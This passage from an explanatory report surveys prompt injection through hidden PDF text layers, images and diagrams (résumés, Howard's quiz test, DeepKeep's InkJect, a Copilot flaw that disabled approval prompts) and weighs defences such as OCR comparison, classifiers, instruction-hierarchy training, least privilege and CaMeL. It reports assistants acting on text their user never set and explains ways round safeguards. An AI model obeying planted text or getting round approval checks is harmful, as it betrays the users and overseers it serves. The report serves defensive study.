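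A larger problem is that the researchers count résumés as prompt injection even when they contain no instruction. These made up 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the newer of their two collections and 95.7% in the older one. Applicants had hidden invented experience, lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement. These are false or concealed claims, closer to the wrong account numbers in Liu and Ming's split-view PDFs than to the sentence in the invoice's diagram. By these percentages, only about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained instructions for a model.

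Applicants may have good reason to hide keywords rather than instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then match those fields against the job. An instruction to hire the candidate fits none of the fields and may be lost, but a hidden skill goes into the skills field. The instructions the team did find were all readable phrases, often combining several tricks, rather than the meaningless strings that researchers compute to attack a particular model.

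The trend is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests when it says that injected résumés have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. In the older collection, their share was 0.6–0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. That last figure is about the same as before ChatGPT existed, when applicants were hiding keywords from people to fool ordinary search software. In the newer collection, the estimated number of injected résumés kept growing, but only because hireEZ's customers were receiving more résumés overall.

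Nobody knows how many of these applicants benefited, because the data didn't include hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to test live systems. *ResumeShield* (2026) summarises controlled experiments by others in which hidden self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them cheated. The advantage collapsed when many candidates cheated.

Some applicants still write commands. In July 2026, Ya'el Courtney, a researcher at Stanford, found hidden prompts in several applications for a laboratory job, according to Search Engine Journal. Some of the prompts included an instruction to the AI not to mention them.

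Companies have tried something similar with typed text in web links. In February 2026, Microsoft reported 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies, which had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opened an AI assistant with a request already filled in, which included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

### The quiz with a sixth problem

Demonstrations with hidden text usually involve something plainly hostile. Schneier's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* describes one in which a researcher named Bargury hid a 300-word malicious prompt for ChatGPT in a shared document about company meeting policies. The victim only wanted a summary of a meeting.

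Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, ran a much milder test. He prepared two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The text layer of the second version also contained a sixth problem (an ordinary quadratic equation) and some odder additions, such as a question about which AI model was reading, a request involving a cryptographic signature and a line from *The Shining*. He gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a complete answer sheet.

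Both assistants answered what was on the page in the clean version. Given the altered version, they also solved the sixth problem correctly, though both noted that it was missing from the printed page. Neither carried out the signature request, repeated the film line, or visibly answered the question about its identity. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content and not as instructions, but it still solved the sixth problem.

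The assistants seem to have recognised the additions that looked like injections but let through the extra problem, which looked like homework. A filter that searches for suspicious wording would probably have done the same. The extra problem contained no attempt to override the user, but it was an injection because the user had not set it.

The assistants' behavior can be defended, since the user asked for a complete answer sheet, and a person who found an extra problem in the file might also have solved it and mentioned where it came from. Howard replies that permission to answer the quiz didn't cover everything software could extract from the file. The disagreement hardly matters for homework, but it does for the invoice agent, because the text layer could contain an extra line item that matches another of the company's open orders. The agent would then pay for goods that don't appear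 on the page, treating this as part of the job. A note about the discrepancy would help only if the clerk read it before the payment cleared.

Howard ran each condition once per assistant and didn't control how either product processed the PDF. Comparison with the clean version makes it very unlikely that the assistants invented the same equation by chance, so the effect is real, but four answer sheets are too few to estimate how often it would happen.

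### InkJect and other demonstrations with pictures

Simple demonstrations with images go back to October 2023, when Willison described an image that Meet Patel had shared. A line of text in it told GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available vision model, to stop describing the image and greet the user, and the model did so. Other demonstrations of this kind include Trail of Bits' images, whose text became readable only after the images were shrunk, and the pop-ups in VPI-Bench.

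DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells security products for AI, announced an attack called InkJect on 1 July. An attacker puts an image with hidden instructions in a public code repository and waits for someone to use a model on that repository. In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker knew. According to the company, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were susceptible.

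The instructions were either too faint for a person to notice or distorted so that OCR software couldn't read them. Distorted text could plausibly get past any filter that checks an OCR transcript of an image, since the model may read what the OCR software missed.

The rest of the announcement is hard to assess because DeepKeep says that success rates varied between models but doesn't give them. "Susceptible" could therefore mean that an attack worked nearly always or once in a hundred attempts. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, an article published by a Russian security news site, says that all four models carried out the instructions in both forms. DeepKeep notified OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither the announcement nor Antipov's article includes a reply from either company.

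DeepKeep also says that the models would have flagged and refused the same attack as text. Injected commands usually work better as text than in images, but DeepKeep's claim could still be true of commands that models have learned to recognise when typed. It can't be checked without counts for both forms. The company is wrong that academics had published little more than one paper on the subject, since Greshake and colleagues and Cao and colleagues, among others, had already written about it.

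Academic researchers have likewise shown that coding agents can follow instructions in an image stored in a repository, according to Malwarebytes.

### No known case with a signed PDF or a diagram

None of these cases involved an injection in a digitally signed PDF, or an attacker using an instruction in a diagram against a deployed agent. The invoice with a sentence among its part labels is still hypothetical, though each step has some experimental support.

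Elliott's case is probably the closest real example of a dishonest signer, because the person vouching for the document was the attacker. Connecticut's rules require people who file documents to certify that they are acting in good faith, and Bush and Gray report that the judge found the hidden text incompatible with that certification. The criminals who sent fake invoices through DocuSign also used a trusted signing process, but they were trying to deceive people rather than AI agents.

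At least one attack used a diagram to send private data out rather than to deliver the instruction. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists a flaw in Cursor, a coding tool that could draw diagrams from text. A diagram could include the address of an image on an outside server, and fetching that image could send the data there.

The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that attackers aren't trying. The court caught Elliott because somebody looked closely at white space on a page. A sentence in a diagram leaves no such white space, and a company that lost money to this kind of attack might blame an ordinary error by the agent.

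### Hidden text as a trap for AI users

One of the preprint authors argued that the hidden prompts were honeypots, meant to expose reviewers who secretly had a chatbot do their reviews. Lin rejected this explanation because the prompts asked for praise, according to Search Engine Journal. An author who wanted to expose an AI reviewer could have told it to refuse.

Elliott's defence fails for much the same reason. He told 404 Media that he was auditing the court and that only two outcomes were possible. Either the court used no AI and nobody would find the text, or an AI would encounter it and confirm that the court was using one. He was wrong about the first, because a person found the text. The second doesn't work either, because a model that obeyed would have produced a ruling in his favour, which he could not have distinguished from winning on the merits. A real audit would have asked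 for some harmless sign that a model had read the text.

Torrielli and colleagues tested traps, which they call integrity probes, meant to reveal when a reviewer uses an AI model. One makes the model refuse to review, one makes it put an invisible watermark in the review, and one sends the reviewer to a web address that alerts the organisers. Refusal and redirection worked more than 98% of the time on both ChatGPT and Gemini. The watermark worked 94.27% of the time on ChatGPT and 88.17% on Gemini.

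Such traps are easiest to justify when a conference bans AI reviews, announces that it may use probes and plants them itself, because submitting authors then gain nothing from them and reviewers know the rules. A teacher could use a quiz like Howard's in the same way, by checking whether a student answered a question that wasn't on the page.

But a triggered probe shows only that software read the text layer. A blind student's screen reader might read the hidden sixth problem aloud, and the student would reasonably answer it. Wermelinger (2025), in *Invisible Ink*, notes that invisible content is everywhere in PDFs, partly because of accessibility features. A reviewer might also have used a chatbot for something the rules allow, such as translation. Probes can also miss people who did break the rules. Both of Howard's assistants pointed out the hidden problem, so a student who read the answer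 sheet could have deleted that problem. Such probes should become less reliable as developers train models to ignore or report injected text, which the invoice company needs them to do.

Prompt injection is easier to justify as a trap for intruders. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes a report on Tracebit, a security company that placed text beside passwords and keys stored on Amazon's cloud. The text contains a request that AI developers train their models to refuse, and a hacking agent that reads it often shuts down. The trap doesn't work on models without such training, which attackers can run on their own computers. It might also stop a company's own agent with a legitimate reason to open the same store.

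## Which defences help, and against which route?

Planted text can reach the invoice agent as visible words in an image or as hidden characters in a text layer, and a valid signature may cover either. Some defences inspect the file before the model receives it, some train the model to ignore planted instructions, and some limit what the agent can do if it follows one.

| Defence | Visible text in an image | Hidden text layer | Validly signed file | Main cost |
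|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the text layer with the page image | No | Mostly | Hidden text only | Up to about a minute per file, some false alarms |
| Filter on extracted text | No | In part | Hidden text only, in part | False alarms |
| Filter with OCR added | In part | In part | In part | OCR time, more false alarms |
| Training the model to rank instructions | In part | In part | In part | Some lost knowledge, more refusals |
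| Least privilege | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | The agent can do less |
| Approval by a person | Stops the action if the person notices | Same | Same | Attention and delay |
| A plan fixed in advance, as in CaMeL | Blocks new actions but not false values | Same | Same | Fewer completed tasks |

A signature doesn't make planted text easier or harder to detect, so the answers for signed files follow from the previous two columns. A company that lets signed files skip the checks loses the protection they provide.

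### Comparing the text layer with the page image

Software can find hidden text by comparing a page's extracted text with an OCR transcript of the rendered page. If the text layer contains an account number that the page doesn't show, the number will be missing from the transcript. This method doesn't require knowing how the text was hidden, whereas Liu and Ming's scanner looks for particular features of a PDF and can miss a trick it doesn't check for.

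The sentence in the invoice's diagram passes this test. If the supplier made the diagram with ordinary PDF text, the sentence appears in both the text layer and the OCR transcript. If the supplier pasted the diagram in as a picture, the sentence appears only in the OCR transcript, which the test doesn't flag. Software could also flag words that are on the page but not in the text layer, but it would then flag every other label in the diagram, the supplier's logo and the whole of any scanned invoice.

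The comparison doesn't change the file, so a company can run it on a signed PDF without invalidating the signature. It could find a sentence that an outside designer hid in an invoice before an honest manager signed it.

### PhantomLint

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes an open-source tool that compares the text in PDFs and web pages with what OCR reads from the page image. The tool first looks for passages similar in meaning to any of ten suspicious phrases, such as a request for a positive review. It then crops the part of the image where each passage should appear, runs OCR on it, and flags any suspicious words that OCR doesn't find. Checking only suspicious passages saves time and prevents OCR errors elsewhere on the page from causing false alarms.

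| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Made for the test, with prompts hidden by nine methods | 26 | All detected |
| Real documents with hidden prompts | 113 | All detected |
| Real documents with visible prompts | 6 | None flagged |
| Papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference | 3,257 | 3 flagged, all false alarms |

At that rate, 10,000 harmless files would produce about nine false alarms. All three actual false alarms came from OCR errors, two on non-English characters and one on very small type. The six documents with visible prompts passed because Murray designed the tool to find only hidden ones. A paper about prompt injection may quote dozens of attacks without hiding anything.

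The perfect detection rate is less informative. Murray started with 17 of the preprints that Lin had identified and found other documents by searching Google for well-known injection phrases, which closely resemble those on the tool's list. Prompts with unusual wording would have been harder for Murray to find and for the tool to flag. Murray chose the conference papers because the organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, yet the tool found none. The papers' authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

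Most of the ten phrases concern peer review or recruitment, so a company that pays invoices would need its own phrases. Even then, the tool would probably miss a hidden account number or an extra line item, because neither is worded like an instruction. For invoices, software could compare the fields that determine the payment, such as the account number and the amount, regardless of the surrounding text.

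On a 2021 laptop, PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds per real document containing prompts. Many of those documents were short CVs. That delay hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days, but it would annoy someone waiting for a chatbot to answer.

### CrackedPDFs

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) trained a classifier to recognise hidden instructions from a PDF's extracted words and structural details, such as text outside the page or in a tiny font. They generated 29,322 PDFs from 4,983 one-page documents, including invoices, and hid instructions in 9,774 of them. The harmless files included matched copies, meant to stop the classifier from relying only on traces left by the software that made the files.

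On 2,919 files kept for testing, the classifier caught 971 of the 973 injected files and falsely flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones, or 4%. Its accuracy on the matched pairs implies that nearly all of those 78 were matched copies, so the false-alarm rate was about 8% for the copies and close to zero for the clean originals. At 8%, 10,000 honest invoices would produce 800 false alarms, but a company's actual number would depend on how many of its suppliers' files looked like the matched copies.

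Two classifiers that used only structural features scored 0.50 and 0.65 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. The combined classifier scored 0.96. A classifier that used only the words got a perfect score, but it relied partly on markers left by the generating software, which real attacks wouldn't contain.

These results come from synthetic files made by one program, and the researchers excluded scans and attackers who adapt to the detector. They also tested the classifier on attack types it had not seen in training. With acrostics, which spread the instruction across a series of letters, it ranked the injected file above its harmless copy only 42% of the time, worse than guessing.

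### Filters that read only text

Another common defence is a filter that looks for wording typical of injections. According to *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), the filters companies use check text but not the pixels of an accompanying image. A sentence in a pasted diagram would bypass such a filter.

Filters can also miss planted text that they receive. When Thienpreecha and Subramanian ran the text of their test files through PromptGuard, a Meta classifier, it caught only about a quarter of the injected files. Extraction had already removed a useful clue, since hidden and visible sentences look the same in plain text.

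A company can add OCR so that the filter also receives the words in images. This should catch some plainly written injections, but a vision model may read text that the OCR software can't. DeepKeep says it exploited this difference in InkJect. The OCR also has to run on the image at the size the model will receive, or it could miss text that appears only when software shrinks the picture. OCR of the page image alone misses hidden characters, so the filter needs the PDF's text layer as well.

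Even with a perfect transcript, the filter may be unable to distinguish an outsider's addition to the deployment diagram from a step the team wrote.

The harness should send the OCR transcript only to the filter. If it also gave the transcript to the model, the safety check would turn a command drawn in an image into typed text, which Qwen3-VL-8B was far more likely to follow.

### Training models to rank instructions

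Developers train models to respect the instruction hierarchy, the order of authority among the system prompt, the user's request and tool results. This training could in principle also protect against text planted in images, whereas Zhang and colleagues' Pictionary helps only when the planted text reaches the model as text.

Most of the research has used only text. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, extended the training to images. They used 7,192 examples, each with a system prompt and a user's request. In half of them the two conflicted. For example, the system prompt might require exactly three paragraphs while the user asked for one. A program rewarded the model for following the system prompt when the two conflicted and the user when they didn't. They trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on typed requests, the same requests drawn as images, or an equal mix.

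They then tested the models with harmful requests. The table gives the share of these requests that the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model fully complied with. All the trained versions also had a system prompt with safety rules.

| Version of the model | Request drawn in an image | Request split between image and text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.97% | 29.00% |
| Safety prompt only | 13.81% | 27.00% |
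| Trained on text | 9.84% | 11.20% |
| Trained on images | 8.45% | 7.40% |
| Trained on both | 0% | 5.40% |

Training on text partly carried over to images, and adding images to the training helped further. Including conflicts in the examples also mattered, because practice at reading requests in images doesn't by itself teach a model when to disregard them. A version trained only on images without conflicts still complied with 22.6% of the split requests.

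The benefit was less consistent when the text in the image was mirrored. On that test, training on text alone raised the smaller model's rate from about 11% to 29%. In some failures, the model's written reasoning correctly identified the conflict between the instructions, but its answer still violated the system prompt.

The study's main limitation for the invoice agent is that it tested conflicts between the system prompt and the user. The researchers told the models to treat instructions in images as user input. That makes sense when users draw their own requests, but it would give a supplier's text the same priority as the clerk's. The results are good evidence that this kind of training can work on words in images, but they don't show that any model gives a stranger's diagram lower priority than its user's request.

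After the training, the larger model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 82.6% to 79.1%. On a separate test of typed requests, it helped with 87.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 96.0% for the original model, although the safety prompt alone caused about half of that drop. The smaller model's reasoning was 35–99% longer after training on both kinds of example than after training on text alone, which would slow its answers.

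Low success rates for fixed attacks can be misleading, because attackers can adapt to a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

### Limiting what the agent can do

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends building agents so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action even if the model follows it. This defence applies whether the text was in pixels or in a text layer, and whether or not the file had a valid signature.

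One way to do this is to follow the principle of least privilege, giving each part of a system only the access it needs. The invoice agent needs to start payments but not to choose where the money goes. The company could replace a payment tool that accepts any account number with one that accepts only a supplier's name and an order number. Ordinary software would then look up the account in the company's records. An agent that obeyed the sentence in the diagram would have nowhere to enter the attacker's account number.

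The company could also separate reading from acting. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model both reads the files and sends the emails, an instruction planted in one file could make it send other files to an attacker. In the safer design, a separate model without tools reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An instruction in a malicious file can then only cause that file to be counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by sending a real one.

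In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) used computer-checked proofs to work out what such limits guarantee in simplified models of agents. In one case from AgentDojo, a bill tells the agent to send an extra payment to the attacker. A list of approved payees blocks payments to all other accounts, but it doesn't stop a second payment to a supplier on the list, which matters if that supplier is the dishonest party. The invoice company could prevent this by having its payment software allow only one payment per order.

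A company could instead remove the agent's payment tool as soon as the agent opens a bill. This blocks every injected payment, but it also stops the agent from paying legitimate bills. The company has to remove the tool no later than when the agent opens the first untrusted document. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows that removing tools later leaves a period in which the model can act on planted text.

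### Asking a person to approve

Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the company needs a way to pay a new account. The agent could prepare the payment and a clerk could approve it after checking it against information from outside the document, for example by phoning the supplier on the number in the company's records. A phone number printed on the invoice wouldn't help, because whoever planted the instruction could have changed the number too. A valid signature can't replace the call, since the signer may not have seen the planted text.

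Each time the clerk approves an invoice payment, the approval should cover only one supplier, one account number and one amount. Dongol's paper on relative security describes an agent whose user approves a reply, but whose software records only that the agent may send one message. Planted text makes the agent send private data first. The software allows this, then blocks the reply the user approved, because the agent has used up the approval. If the approval covers only the exact message, the software blocks the private data.

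The agent also mustn't be able to change the approval settings. Dongol gives the example of a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. A comment in a source file could instruct Copilot's agent to switch off its approval prompts and then run a command. This was possible because the agent could edit the settings file without permission. The editor, VS Code, now asks the user before the agent changes such files.

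Approvals take time, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. If the company receives 10,000 invoices a month and each approval takes two minutes, approving every payment would take about 333 hours, and the clerks would probably stop reading closely long before the end. If one invoice in 100 names a new account, a ten-minute phone call for each of those would take about 17 hours. Calling only about new accounts would take much less time and focus the clerks on the payments most likely to go to a thief.

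### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A stricter design prevents planted text from adding any tool calls. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this idea by having the privileged model write its plan as a computer program. It would handle the invoices roughly as follows:

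1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request. Without seeing any invoice, it writes a program that opens each one, finds the order number and amount, looks up the order, and pays if they match.
2. The quarantined model reads an invoice, including the diagram, and returns the order number and amount.
3. The software that runs the program tracks which values came from the invoice. Before each tool call, it checks them against the company's rules, such as a rule that an account number may never come from an invoice.

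If the quarantined model follows the sentence in the diagram, it may return a wrong value, but it can't add another payment, because the program has no step for one. Better wording wouldn't get the attacker around this limit, because the privileged model never reads the sentence.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL lowers task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a larger drop when they tested five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. But on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or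 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well. The security benefit varied by model. CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks have worked on every leading model covered by large-scale tests.

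All the attacks that still worked exploited messages between agents. In one, an agent copied website text containing a planted command into its instructions to a second agent, whose privileged model treated the command as part of a trusted request. The company would create the same weakness if its invoice agent pasted an invoice's text into a request to a separate payment agent. Sending data separately from instructions reduced the attack success rate to zero, but lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

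### Agents that work from screenshots

Those tests used text, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots, where planted words can appear in the image. The planner has no access to the screen, so it must write a program in advance with a branch for each expected situation, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A quarantined vision model then locates buttons and checks conditions in the screenshots, and the program follows the matching branch.

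The resulting plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A company could avoid much of this added complexity and lost performance by giving its invoice agent direct access to files and payment software instead of having it click through a banking website.

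An attacker can still influence which of the planned branches the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The vision model detected a cookie notice, so the program clicked on it as planned and opened the attacker's website. The researchers also tried checking the vision model's output against the page's code or a second vision model, and built attacks against each check. They expect any such check to work only some of the time.

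### False values inside an approved plan

On an invoice, the equivalent of branch steering is a wrong value. Suppose an order is for £4,900 and the sentence in the diagram instructs the quarantined model to report a total of £9,400. The program runs as written and pays the right supplier, but if it pays whatever total the model reports, the company overpays by £4,500. Software can prevent this by comparing the total with the order, but it can't check a cost that the order leaves open, such as delivery.

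Dongol argues that some of these injections give an attacker nothing new. If a user tells an agent to pay an invoice that contains an instruction to change the payee, the agent makes the same payment as if the invoice had named that payee from the start. An instruction to make an additional payment is different, because an agent that ignored instructions in the invoice would pay only once, whatever the invoice contained.

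The argument is sound if the attacker controls the whole invoice, and it is right that the real mistake is taking the payee from the invoice at all. It is weaker if the attacker can change only the diagram, or if a clerk also looks at the page. A clerk would probably notice an unfamiliar name in the payee field but could easily miss a sentence among the part labels.

Ordinary software should also decide whether an invoice matches its order, because a model can get even a simple comparison wrong. In the online game Tensor Trust, players protected accounts with prompts that told a model to grant access only to someone who entered a secret code. Dongol found one 18-character input that the model had accepted for 43 accounts with 36 different codes. An exact string comparison would have rejected it every time. He selected those accounts as examples, so they don't show how often the input succeeds.

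A false summary is harder to prevent because writing a summary is part of the agent's job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. If the plan is fixed in advance, text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can change anything in the body of the email. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) lists a similar open problem for its own defence, which can't yet check the meaning of free-form text inside a valid request.

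The invoice agent could therefore tell the clerk that everything is in order when it isn't, without breaking any rule about tools. The company can reduce this risk by not relying on the summary. Its software could show the supplier's name, account number and amount from the invoice beside the company's own records and highlight any difference. The clerk would still have to open the invoice to check anything the records don't cover, such as whether the diagram shows the right equipment.
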